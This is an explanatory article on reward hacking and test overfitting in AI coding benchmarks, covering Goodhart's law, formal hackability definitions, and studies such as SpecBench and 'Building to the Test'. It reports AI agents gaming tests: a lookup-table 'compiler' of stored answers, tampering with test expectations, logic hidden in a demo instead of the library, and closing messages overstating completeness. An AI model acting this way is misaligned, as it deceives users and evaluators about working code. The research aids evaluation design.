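# Gaming AI benchmarks with large volumes of code or text

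## Tests, scores and Goodhart's law

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, meant to measure what an AI system can do. A task may be to repair a bug, write a compiler from scratch, or answer a medical question in a few paragraphs. The grader is whatever assigns the score. For code, it is usually a suite of automatic tests. For prose, it may be a rubric (a checklist of things that earn points), a second model acting as judge, or a person. Nobody can directly measure the ability to write working software, so every grader measures a proxy, a stand-in that is easier to count.

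Gaming a benchmark means raising the score without doing more of what the score is meant to measure. Researchers also call this reward hacking, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. They use the term whether or not the system intends it. One way to game a benchmark is to produce a large amount of output, which works with both code and prose.

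### How a test suite turns a program into a number

A test runs the program on one chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The pass rate is the share of tests the program passes. Many coding benchmarks are stricter and count a task as solved only if the program passes every test, so their headline score is the share of tasks solved.

The tests often come from the history of real software projects. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes an automated pipeline that starts from a pull request (a proposed change to a shared code base) that fixed a reported issue. The pipeline separates the repair from the tests that came with it and returns the code to its state before the repair. The resulting check is valid only if it fails on the broken code and passes on the repaired code. This requirement is sensible but modest, since meeting it shows only that the tests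 can distinguish two particular programs.

A coding agent usually does the work. This is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a loop until it marks the task as done. Visible tests are those the agent can run, or get results from, while it works. Hidden tests are used only for grading, and the agent cannot access them.

A sorting function shows why the difference matters. Suppose a program must put any list of numbers in ascending order, and the three visible tests use the lists [3, 1, 2], [5, 4] and the empty list. One candidate program makes a single left-to-right pass through the list, swapping each neighbouring pair that is out of order. This is the first pass of bubble sort, which its author forgot to repeat. Another candidate returns a stored answer for each of the three test lists and returns any other list unchanged. Four hidden tests use [3, 2, 1], [4, 3, 2, 1],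 [2, 1, 2] and [1, 2, 3].

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sort | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 0 points |
| Single sweep | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 50 points |
| Stored answers | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 75 points |

The gap is a program's visible pass rate minus its hidden pass rate. All three programs get the same result on the visible tests, but two of those results are false passes (also called "false positives"), meaning that the check accepts output that does not do the task. The program with stored answers is an example of special-casing, which is code that handles the tested inputs but not the general problem. The program that makes a single sweep contains an ordinary mistake that the tests happened to miss.

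Tests can also produce false failures by rejecting correct answers. If the task is to sort people by age and two of them are forty, either order is correct, but a poorly written test may accept only one. The Qwen Team found real tests that required a typographical error in the output, and instructions that referred to private Slack discussions. Such defects were much more common among tasks that their model never solved, so a low score can also mislead.

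Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built a benchmark around the gap. Each of its 30 tasks, from a parser for the JSON data format to an operating system kernel, has a written specification, a visible suite and a hidden suite. The visible tests exercise the specified features one at a time. The hidden tests combine them. In the task of building a database, for example, the visible tests try joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a hidden test may require all three in a single query. For a program *c* with visible pass rate *s*<sub>vis</sub> and hidden pass rate *s*<sub>hid</sub>, the gap is

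Δ(*c*) = *s*<sub>vis</sub>(*c*) − *s*<sub>hid</sub>(*c*).

The hidden tests check only what the specification requires. Every task also has a reference implementation that passes both test suites, so impossible tests can't explain a gap between scores on the two suites.

Zhao and colleagues treat any gap above zero as gaming of the proxy. That is a little strong, because combining features is harder than handling them separately, and an honest programmer who lacked the skill would also leave a gap. Even they do not consider the most common failure they describe, features written as separate pieces that cannot share information, to be deliberate. The gap measures how far the visible score overstates how well the program works. A gap of zero does not show that the program works, since a program that fails every test also has a gap of zero.

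A full score on the hidden test suite doesn't prove that a program is correct either, because the suite is finite. In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1988) explained why finite testing is less reliable for programs than for other devices. Someone can try a hammer on the smallest and largest nails in a range and trust it for the sizes in between. The same inference fails for a program, because changing a single bit can have drastic effects. Dijkstra insisted that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that a program has none.

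### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the measures the banks had chosen seemed to be the worst affected. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...".

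In a later account, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the economist Goodhart calls the original remark a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. In an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart says the line is better known than perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

Most people now quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The American psychologist Donald Campbell had arrived at a related law independently and perhaps earlier. "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making," Campbell wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to distort the processes it should monitor. One of Campbell's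 examples was school tests, which give some indication of achievement under normal teaching, but less once the score becomes the purpose of the teaching.

Goodhart's wording describes a correlation that stops holding, which can happen without anyone cheating, while Campbell's describes people responding to the measure. Either problem can make a benchmark score misleading.

Lines of code are the plainest example in software, because programmers can raise the count just by writing more. *Software productivity*, a textbook's companion page, describes lines of source code per programmer-month as a widely used measure of programmer productivity. The measure can mislead even when nobody is trying to exploit it. *Cross-language productivity comparisons* gives the example of a system that takes 5,000 lines in assembly language, which spells out the machine's individual steps, or 1,500 lines in the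 more expressive language C. The assembly programmer looks more productive for delivering the same system, unless the assembly version takes more than three times as long to finish.

Dijkstra objected that counting lines of code encourages people to write insipid code, and thought they should be counted as "lines spent" instead. The standard anecdote comes from Apple, where, according to the Computer History Museum's *MacPaint and QuickDraw Source Code*, managers of the Lisa computer project in 1982 made programmers report each week how many lines they had written. Bill Atkinson had just rewritten part of the graphics software, making it six times faster and 2,000 lines shorter, so he entered "-2000" on the form. A few weeks later the managers stopped asking him to fill it in. The blog post *It's striking so quickly the industry forgets that lines of code* (2025) complains that the software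 industry has already forgotten the lesson.

A test suite is a far better proxy for code quality than a line count, since padding alone does not pass a test. But people learned to trust pass rates on programs written mostly by programmers who were trying to make them work. An agent that edits and reruns its code until the tests pass is optimizing for the pass rate itself, so passing may be weaker evidence that the code works.

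### Four ways a score and a goal come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms. In the basic setup, someone cares about a goal *G* but can observe only a metric *M*, and keeps whatever scores above a threshold *c*. The mechanisms often occur together but call for different remedies.

**Regressional.** The metric is the goal plus noise, *M* = *G* + ε, so selecting for a high *M* also selects for a high ε. Suppose the true quality of a large batch of programs varies around the average with a standard deviation of 5 points, and luck in the choice of tests adds independent noise of the same size. If both follow normal distributions, a program that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better than average. The top score on a leaderboard therefore tends to include some luck. Manheim and Garrabrant regard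 this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest variant to beat, using the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. The two positions are compatible because anyone who knows the size of the noise can lower their estimate of the winner's quality, but this doesn't make the winner any better.

**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when a relationship that holds over the ordinary range fails at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A higher pass rate may track software quality quite well among programs written in good faith, but a program that has survived hundreds of rounds of editing against one visible test suite may get a perfect score in a way that good-faith programs hardly ever do. For example, a "compiler" may look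 up stored answers. This variant is harder to anticipate than plain noise because data on ordinary programs would not reveal it.

**Causal Goodhart** occurs when someone changes the metric, or something linked to it, and the change doesn't carry over to the goal. For example, a teacher who alters students' grades doesn't teach them anything. Suppose a rubric awards points for documentation because careful programmers usually produce both well-built programs and thorough documentation. A model can then earn points by writing more documentation without improving the program. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length: if informative answers happen to be long, a judge that learns to reward length will get longer answers that are no better.

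The last variant, **adversarial** Goodhart, involves a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant tie it to Campbell's law and to the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. In benchmarking, the second party is an agent that was rewarded in training for passing tests and finds a way to pass that the test author never considered, such as writing code that detects when it is being tested. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton left this variant out of their results because the models they studied were too weak for such strategies, though they expected that to change. Models have since become capable of them. In 2026 the Qwen Team recorded test tampering, among other behaviours, while training a coding model.

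In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further stops helping the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between metric and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. When large errors are common enough, selecting hard for high scores mostly selects for those errors. The result does not transfer directly to test suites, because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, but it suggests that a suite's average error matters less than whether any worthless program can pass every test.

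### When a proxy is hackable

A more exact way to ask that question comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They consider policies, rules that fix what a system does in each situation, possibly with some randomness. Let *J*₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under one reward function, and *J*₂(π) its expected total under another. The pair of reward functions is hackable if the available policies include two, π and π′, such that

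*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

A proxy and a true reward are a hackable pair if switching from one available option to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If no switch does this, the pair is unhackable, and optimizing the proxy, however far, cannot lower the true reward.

In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the proxy gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen, the proxy and the owner's preferences form an unhackable pair, because the proxy never ranks a worse result above a better one. If the proxy gives points only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Even a proxy that covers every room can fail. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth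 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner but the proxy gives one point for each, cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen alone, even though the two rooms are worth only 2.5 together. A test suite that counts every test equally has the same flaw whenever one feature matters more than several others combined.

The main theorem is that if the system may choose among all policies, including random ones, every proxy is hackable except in two cases: a reward gives every policy the same value, or the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. A policy determines how often, on average, the system takes each action in each state (with later steps discounted), and the expected reward is a weighted sum of those frequencies. Two reward functions that rank policies differently use different weights, so some small shift in the frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other.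 If the set of policies allows small shifts in every direction, that shift leads to another permitted policy, and the pair is hackable. Keeping only policies that already do well does not help, because that set still allows such shifts.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and actions, and that the reward at each moment depends only on the current step. It does not extend to finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any such set, unless all its policies behave alike, a non-trivial unhackable proxy exists. They also concede that their definition may be too strict, since it counts misrankings that no training process would encounter. A hackable proxy is one that somebody could exploit, which is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The Qwen Team cite this work when they call reward hacking an inevitable result of sustained optimization, but the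 theorem does not prove this.

The definition applies to test suites without any theorem if programs take the place of policies. Suppose the task is to sort lists. One program returns stored answers for the tested lists and garbage for everything else, while another sorts every list correctly except one, which happens to be in the suite. The first program has the higher pass rate even though the second is very nearly perfect. Such a pair exists for any finite test suite if the function has unlimited possible inputs, so it is more useful to ask how easily a system will stumble on the bad program and how much pressure pushes it toward that program.

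Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) give a later definition, closer to that practical worry, in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving, and require that the proxy correlate with the true reward under it. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic example, the base policy is typical human driving and the proxy is average speed, which normally goes with short commutes. For code, the question is whether optimizing for the tests leaves the user with worse software than the model would have written without them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues.

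### Where volume comes in

Large output makes a false pass easier to produce or harder to notice, and it does so by three routes.

Much of what a large program does can go untested and unread. Zhao and colleagues observe that agents now write more code than any developer can meaningfully review, which leaves the test suite as the only check. The reference implementations in their benchmark average 19,500 lines, and each task has an average of 59 visible tests, or about one test for every 330 lines.

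Volume can also come from making many attempts, even if each is short. If only one attempt has to pass, the grader's rare mistakes are no longer rare in the final results, because picking the highest-scoring attempt selects false passes as readily as real ones. This is regressional Goodhart with a very large batch of attempts.

The third concerns prose and any other output that a judge assesses by reading. A longer answer can satisfy more items on a rubric and look more thorough. The Qwen Team report that length can also be used to exploit judges that read a web page's source code without running it.

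Other ways of cheating a benchmark don't require large volumes of code or text. An agent can change an expected value in the tests if it has write access to them, or look up the published fix if it has internet access. The Qwen Team counted such behaviour in training runs of one of their models. The agent tampered with the tests' expected results in 3.7% of runs, and 47% of these runs succeeded, compared with 60% of runs overall. It retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of runs, of which 72% succeeded. Locking the test files and cutting off network access would block much of this, but neither would catch a program that passes an unaltered test suite because the suite checks so little of it.

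## How code can pass its tests without doing the job

A program can pass an unaltered test suite and still be of little use to the person who asked for it. The agent may have stored the answers to the tests, built features that work separately but break when combined, or put working code somewhere the user can't reuse it. Two studies from mid-2026 describe in detail how these failures happen.

### Memorized answers

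One SpecBench task is to write a C compiler from scratch. A compiler translates code in a language such as C into instructions for a processor. Zhao and colleagues gave the agent 46 visible tests of individual language features, such as pointers and functions. Each test supplies a small C program and passes if the compiled program produces the expected output.

A real compiler splits the source text into words and symbols, works out the grammatical structure and generates instructions from that structure. In one run Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skipped all of this. The machine already had a working C compiler, GCC, so the agent put the visible test programs through GCC and saved what they printed. The "compiler" it delivered only had to look up the right answer:

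```
# Once, while building
for each program in visible_tests:
    answers[hash(program.text)] = what the program prints
                                  when GCC compiles it

# The delivered "compiler"
compile(source):
    answer = answers[hash(source)]
    return instructions that print answer
```

A hash is a short fingerprint of a text. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character almost always gives a different one. Suppose a visible test contains a program that adds 2 and 3 and prints the result. The fake compiler computes the program's fingerprint, finds "5" stored under it and outputs instructions that print 5 without adding the two numbers. If someone changes the 3 to a 4, the new fingerprint matches no entry and the compiler has no answer.

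The table of stored answers was 2,900 lines long. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the 299 hidden ones.

The same run had already produced a genuine compiler, which was 7,900 lines long and passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It would have been more useful for compiling C, but the agent was working inside a search procedure that favours the candidate with the highest visible score, so the procedure discarded the genuine compiler and kept the fake.

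The fake was a little over a third as long as the program it replaced, so the exploit doesn't depend on length, and a reviewer looking for suspiciously bulky code would have picked the wrong program. The trick was worthwhile because the task was so large. The reference implementation for the C compiler has about 50,000 lines, or roughly 1,100 for each of the 46 visible tests, so storing the 46 answers is much less work than writing a program to produce them.

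Hidden tests with new inputs catch this form of false pass very reliably, because a stored answer doesn't work for an input the agent has never seen. To stop models from getting by with a lookup table, the research group Epoch AI withholds a set of end-to-end tests in MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models reimplement existing programs without access to the original code.

### Features built separately

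Code can also fail its hidden tests when the agent has made a real attempt at every feature. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a database that answers queries in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from tables.

Suppose a company keeps two tables. The `employees` table has the columns `name` and `dept_id`, and lists Ana in department 1, Ben in department 1 and Chloe in department 2. The `departments` table has the columns `id` and `city`, and places department 1 in Oslo and department 2 in Lima. Someone wants to know which cities have more than one employee:

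```
SELECT city, COUNT(*)
FROM employees JOIN departments ON dept_id = id
GROUP BY city
HAVING COUNT(*) > 1
```

JOIN matches each employee with the right department, GROUP BY collects the matched rows by city, and HAVING keeps only the groups that meet a condition. The correct answer is Oslo, with two employees. Here is a simplified program with the kind of fault that Zhao and colleagues describe:

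```
run(query):
    rows = read(query.first_table)
    if query has JOIN:
        rows = join(rows, query.second_table)
    if query has GROUP BY:
        columns = columns_of(query.first_table)   # the mistake
        position = find(query.group_column, columns)
        rows = group(rows, position)
    if query has HAVING:
        rows = keep_matching_groups(rows, query.condition)
    return rows
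```

The JOIN step works and produces three rows with the columns `name`, `dept_id`, `id` and `city`. The GROUP BY step then looks for `city` in the column list of `employees`, which contains only `name` and `dept_id`, so the query fails. The HAVING step is correct but never runs.

None of this shows up when the tests cover the features one at a time. A test of JOIN alone gets the right rows. A test that groups employees by `dept_id` also works, because that column is in the first table, and so does a test that filters those groups. This toy version can be fixed by changing one line so that GROUP BY uses the columns of the rows it receives. The problem was worse in the SpecBench programs, whose separate pieces had no shared record of column names, the abbreviations a query gives to tables, the structure of joined tables or running totals.

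One such database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. These percentages are rough because the task has only 15 visible and 11 hidden tests, so each hidden test is worth about nine points. Four passes out of eleven would round to 36%, so the reported 35% may be an average or a weighted score. Even so, one unlucky test could not explain a 65-point gap.

To see whether the agent would write a better database if the visible tests required one, Zhao and colleagues expanded the visible suite with tests that combine features and left the hidden suite unchanged. On the SQL task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests the agent could connect the features but hadn't because the original tests didn't require it. On the C compiler the same change widened the gap by 25 points, as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests that required conflicting changes to tightly connected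 code. On several other tasks the gap barely moved. Some of these programs therefore fail because the visible tests don't require features to work together, and others because combining the features is hard.

Zhao and colleagues also inspected some of the generated programs by hand and sorted them into genuine solutions, programs whose features were built in isolation, programs that miss edge cases, and deliberate exploits. Deliberate exploits were rare, and isolated features and missed edge cases accounted for a much larger share of the failures. Weaker models produced fewer genuine solutions and more programs with isolated features than stronger models did. A buyer of agent-written code is much more likely to receive something like the SQL database than something like the lookup-table compiler.

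### Behaviour built in the wrong place

In both examples so far, the program gives wrong answers that better tests would reveal. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) describes programs that behave correctly in nearly every test but still aren't what the user asked for.

The three Microsoft researchers asked coding agents to write a software library, a set of parts that other programmers can import into their own applications. The agents had to reproduce the data table from Fluent UI, the library behind the interfaces of Office 365 and Teams. The original table is about 5,800 lines of code for React, a framework for building web pages, and the new one had to behave the same way in Angular, a rival framework. The agents could read and run the original, which served as the specification, so they had little room to misunderstand what the table should do.

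The grader was a suite of 222 tests that operate a web browser. A test might click a column heading and check that the rows change order. The tests cannot examine a library directly, because there is nothing to click until someone puts the table on a page, so they run against a demo, a small application that displays the table. A proper demo imports the library and uses it to run the table, but the tests cannot check whether it does.

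Ma and colleagues compared three conditions:

- The agent had no access to the tests, which the researchers ran only after it had finished.
- The agent could run the tests at any time and see each test's name and result, but not its code. The instructions called the tests "a development aid, not as the goal".
- The agent had the same access, but the instructions left out that warning and some other guidance.

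Every run used the same task description, which required standalone, reusable building blocks and ruled out "monolithic demos". The agents were two versions of GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Each did three runs per condition, for a total of 18.

#### The library audit

A browser test can't show whether the table on the page comes from the library, so Ma and colleagues checked the code itself. They looked at four parts of the table, which track row selection, sort order, column widths, and keyboard focus. For each part, a script found the relevant library code and the demo, then counted the places where the demo uses the library's code.

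There are three possible findings. The demo may use the library, as it should. The library may contain a working version, but the demo uses its own copy instead, which leaves the library code dead. Or the library may have no working version, so the behaviour exists only in the demo. The table below counts a part as detached if its library code is dead or missing.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7: tests passed (detached parts) | GPT-5.5: tests passed (detached parts) |
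|---|---|---|
| No access to tests | 177 (0), 165 (0), 189 (0) | 148 (0), 166 (0), 173 (0) |
| Access, with warning | 222 (0), 222 (0), 222 (0) | 221 (3), 222 (3), 161 (0) |
| Access, no warning | 222 (0), 222 (1), 222 (3) | 222 (3), 221 (4), 221 (3) |

Eleven runs scored 221 or 222, but the whole library was in use in only four of them. In the other seven it was partly or entirely detached, and nobody could tell from the score which runs these were.

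Counting references in source code can give wrong results, so Ma and colleagues also ran an experiment. They replaced a piece of library code with a version that does nothing, left everything else alone and reran the relevant tests. If the demo depends on that code, some tests have to fail. In one Claude run, disabling the code that resizes columns broke 12 of the 29 resizing tests. In a GPT-5.5 run with the same perfect overall score, disabling the equivalent code broke none of them, because the demo was using its own copy.

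They repeated this for all twelve parts the audit had found dead, and no test result changed. When they disabled two pieces of keyboard-navigation code that the audit had found in use, 15 of 34 tests failed in one run and 7 of 34 in another. The audit was right in all fifteen checks.

The most extreme submission, from GPT-5.5 in the condition without the warning, was a single 1,758-line file with no library directory. In its closing message, the agent described a reimplementation with "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" and said all 222 tests had passed, though 221 passed in the researchers' own run. A programmer who wanted to use this table in another application would have to extract the logic from the demo by hand.

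#### What test access changed

Access to the tests also helped a lot. Without it, every agent produced an incomplete table, with between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours missing or wrong. The agents had checked their work with small tests of their own, which never tried clicking and dragging in a browser. One Claude agent considered a browser test but decided it had done enough. With access, Claude passed all 222 tests in all six runs, and four of those runs made full use of the library.

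The agents also worked much longer when they had the tests. Claude's runs took 17 to 27 minutes without the tests and 65 to 221 minutes with them. In the runs with access, it ran the tests 35 to 114 times. Part of the rise in the scores may come from the extra work.

Even Claude's good runs with access left out things the browser tests don't check for. The three libraries it built without access each included the file needed to publish it as a package and 10 or 11 test files. None of the six it built with access had either.

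Claude detached parts of the library in two of its six runs with access to the tests, both without a warning in the instructions against treating the tests as the goal. GPT-5.5 did so in five of six, with or without the warning. In the exception, which scored 161, it opened the test tool's help page but never ran a test, and finished in about nine minutes with a real but incomplete library. Ma and colleagues conclude that using the tests leads to detachment and that access alone does not. That conclusion fits the other results, but a single run is weak evidence for it.

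Withholding the test code evidently didn't prevent the problem. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) found a similar limit with bug fixes. When models could see a set of generated tests, they revised 22 fixes to pass them, but 14 of the 22 then failed the hidden tests. Telling the model only whether it had passed made the fixes agree less closely with the generated tests, but overfitting stayed high, and slightly fewer fixes passed the hidden tests.

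An agent probably writes the logic twice because browser test failures appear in the demo, and editing the demo is the quickest fix. This mostly did not happen with keyboard navigation, which stayed in the library in 10 of the 11 runs that had a demo. Ma and colleagues note that the original React code provides navigation as handlers to attach to the page, but sorting and selection as objects that track data. They leave open whether that explains the difference.

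The study covers one task and two agents, and its authors present it as proof that the problem exists, without estimating how common it is. The zeros for the runs without access are weaker evidence than they look. Those agents delivered no demo that the tests could use, so the researchers wrote one for each library and made it use the library. These runs could therefore hardly have shown an agent bypassing its library. One of the six libraries had no code for arrow-key navigation, which might well have counted as missing if the agent had supplied a demo. The scores for these runs also depend on the researchers' demos. An early version of one demo supplied behaviour that the library lacked, and correcting it lowered that run's score from 170 to 148.

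Hidden tests, the usual defence against false passes, may not catch detached code. They exposed the lookup table and the disconnected SQL features because those programs gave wrong answers to new questions. A demo that contains a complete, working table gives right answers, so it would probably pass hidden browser tests too, and the gap between its visible and hidden test scores would be close to zero. To catch this failure, a grader has to inspect where the code is, disable it and see what breaks, or build a new application from the library alone.

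### Whether to call this reward hacking

Few people would object to calling the lookup-table compiler reward hacking. The other two cases are harder to classify, and the two research teams disagree about how broadly to apply the term.

Zhao and colleagues apply the term to any gap, so it covers the SQL database and even a 186,000-line C compiler, for which "hack" is a very loose description. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler under human supervision, and not for SpecBench. It passed over 97% of the hidden tests that combine features in valid programs. Its 14.5-point gap came almost entirely from accepting invalid programs that it should have rejected, which its developers' test suite had never checked.

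Ma and colleagues say that their agents were not cheating, and that what they found differs from reward hacking because their tests were a fair proxy. A correct library passes all 222 tests, the agents could not read the test code, and the instructions never made a perfect score the goal.

If a correct library passes every test, the tests produce no false failures, but they may still produce false passes, and the audit found seven runs with detached parts. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable when one option scores higher than another but is worth less to the user. The single-file demo passed 221 tests but contained no library, while one of GPT-5.5's runs without test access passed 173 and contained a real one. For a user who wants a library to build on, these two results fit the definition, even if the tests never fail a correct library.

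Other definitions are broad enough to include both cases. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes reward hacking as an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, and adds that the agent is often optimizing the objective exactly as specified. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) counts several mechanisms as reward hacking, including neglect of unmeasured qualities, which fairly describes SQL features that don't connect and a library that no test covers.

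Google DeepMind (2020) attributes the fault to the task specification, a term it uses broadly to include reward design and the choice of training environment. In the Microsoft experiment, the test results were the closest thing to a reward. The tests measured something slightly different from the intended task, which the written instructions described correctly.

Another objection concerns the word "reward". In *steve2152's Shortform*, Byrnes agrees that it is bad that OpenAI's model o3 lies and cheats, but asks why everyone calls this reward hacking. Byrnes would keep the term for getting a high reward in reinforcement learning in ways the reward's designer did not want. An agent writing a data table for a user isn't receiving any reward at that moment.

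The LessWrong post *confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes *misspecified-reward exploitation* from *task gaming*. Misspecified-reward exploitation happens in training, when a flawed reward reinforces behaviour that the developers didn't want. Task gaming is taking shortcuts on a task that someone has set in plain language. They often occur together, but either can occur alone. A model may learn to flatter people because training rewarded flattery, without gaming any task. A model may start to game tasks after training on documents about reward hacking, even if no faulty reward reinforced the behaviour. Fixing the rewards used in training may therefore not remove a habit that came from somewhere else.

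Neither SpecBench nor *Building to the Test* examined how its models were trained, so by these definitions they could show task gaming at most. The lookup-table compiler is a partial exception because the search procedure selected programs by their test scores, which is a kind of optimization pressure even though no training took place.

"Gaming" suggests that the agent knew what it was doing, and the evidence on that is mixed. Early in one run, GPT-5.5 wrote that it was checking the original's code in order to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and it delivered a library without working selection, sorting or resizing. But in another run, Claude set out to learn the "minimum implementation needed" to satisfy the tests, and it finished with a perfect score and a library fully in use. Agents whose closing messages describe incomplete libraries as complete could be dishonest,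 or they may have failed to notice what they had left out. Ma and colleagues consider both explanations. If the agent is being dishonest, they write, it is "gaming a proxy it knows to be a proxy", which is hard to reconcile with their earlier statement that it isn't cheating.

Measuring hacking by the gap between two checkers' scores also counts honest mistakes. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems, each with a checker that a model can exploit and a secure one. The researchers measured hacking by how much more reward the exploitable checker gave than the secure one. In one training run, many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the weaker checker missed.

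*Correlated Proxies* counts a result as reward hacking only if it falls below a baseline, regardless of intent. The lookup-table compiler clearly qualifies, since it passed 0% of the hidden tests and the program it replaced passed 43%. For the data table, the runs without test access can serve as a rough baseline. Compared with those runs, GPT-5.5's detached libraries count as reward hacking if the user needs a reusable library, but as an improvement if the user only needs a page with a working table. Claude's four intact libraries are an improvement in either case.

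The SQL database has no such baseline, because every agent in SpecBench worked with visible tests. The term "test overfitting" fits it better because it is more neutral and implies nothing about motive. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* uses it for code that passes the tests available during development but fails the hidden ones. Researchers on automatic program repair needed terms for this well before language models wrote much code. According to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), they called a repair that passes every test but is still wrong a "plausible patch" or an "overfitting patch".

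## Why the problem grows with the size of the program

A program with 40 features needs 40 tests to try each feature once. The same 40 features form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Adding another 40 features doubles the number of single-feature tests but roughly quadruples the number of pairs, to 3,160. The SQL database failed on combinations of this kind.

A program with 40 features has 780 pairs of features, but most pairs are harmless because many features never touch the same data. Programmers also don't write separate code for each pair. A shared record of column names, which the SQL database lacked, makes many pairs work at once, but single-feature tests can't show whether it exists. If only 2% of the 780 pairs are broken, the program has about 16 faults and can still pass all 40 single-feature tests.

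Tests that combine features find such faults more efficiently, since a test that uses five features at once tries ten pairs.

### The size trend in SpecBench

The 30 tasks in Zhao and colleagues' SpecBench range from a JSON parser, whose reference implementation has 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel of 110,000 lines. The others include a spreadsheet engine, a Game Boy emulator and a JavaScript engine. The agent starts from code with unwritten functions, and the specification warns that people will use the features together.

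In each run, a search program repeatedly ran a coding agent, scored each version of the code on the visible tests and picked a version to develop further. The study took about 2,000 runs and cost roughly $39,000 in model fees. OpenAI's Codex used GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode used DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3-Coder, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax-M2.7. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the exact gaps describe the models of early 2026.

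Visible scores were close to full marks in most settings, but hidden scores were often far lower. The 90th-percentile gap between the two, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points (28 in the paper's abstract) for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference implementation. The average gap also grew with size, though not necessarily as fast. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines. Among tasks over 25,000 lines it was 100 points, meaning a perfect visible score with no hidden tests passed.

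On this trend, the 90th-percentile gap grows by about 26 points from the average short task (5,100 lines) to the average long one (45,600 lines), and by about 50 points from the JSON parser to the kernel.

The trend is loose, though. Its R² is 0.21, so the length of the reference implementation accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues point out that some small tasks involve awkward interactions between features, while some large programs divide neatly into independent parts. The evidence is also weaker than the number of runs suggests, because many runs share a task and only eight or nine tasks are long (the count differs between the paper's summary and its full list). The long tasks include the C compiler task, which produced the lookup table, and the SQL database task, which has only 11 hidden tests.

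### What else changes with size

"Size" here means the length of the reference implementation, not the agent's own program. The lookup-table compiler had 2,900 lines, but it counts as a 50,000-line case. The trend is therefore about large tasks and does not show that longer submissions are more often fake.

Large jobs in SpecBench also have far fewer visible tests relative to their size. The last column of the table below divides the average number of visible tests by the average length of the reference implementation.

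| Reference implementation | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

The average long program is nine times the length of the average short one but has only one more visible test. At the extremes, the JSON parser has 30 visible tests per 1,000 lines, and the kernel has about one per 3,000 lines. Because longer programs also tend to have fewer tests per line, the effect of size can't be separated from the effect of sparse testing in this trend. The trend might be much flatter in a benchmark with 500 visible tests for each large program.

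The programming language also changes with length, since seven of the nine short tasks use Python, while the long ones all use C except for one in Go. Agents did not get proportionally more time for the larger tasks. Each call to an agent could last up to ten minutes, or twenty for compilers, and a search typically finished in two to four hours. A person given four hours to write a kernel would probably also concentrate on the visible tests.

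When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combine features, in one version about as hard as the hidden tests, the gap shrank on the SQL database but grew on the C compiler. If poor tests were the whole explanation, the gap should have shrunk everywhere.

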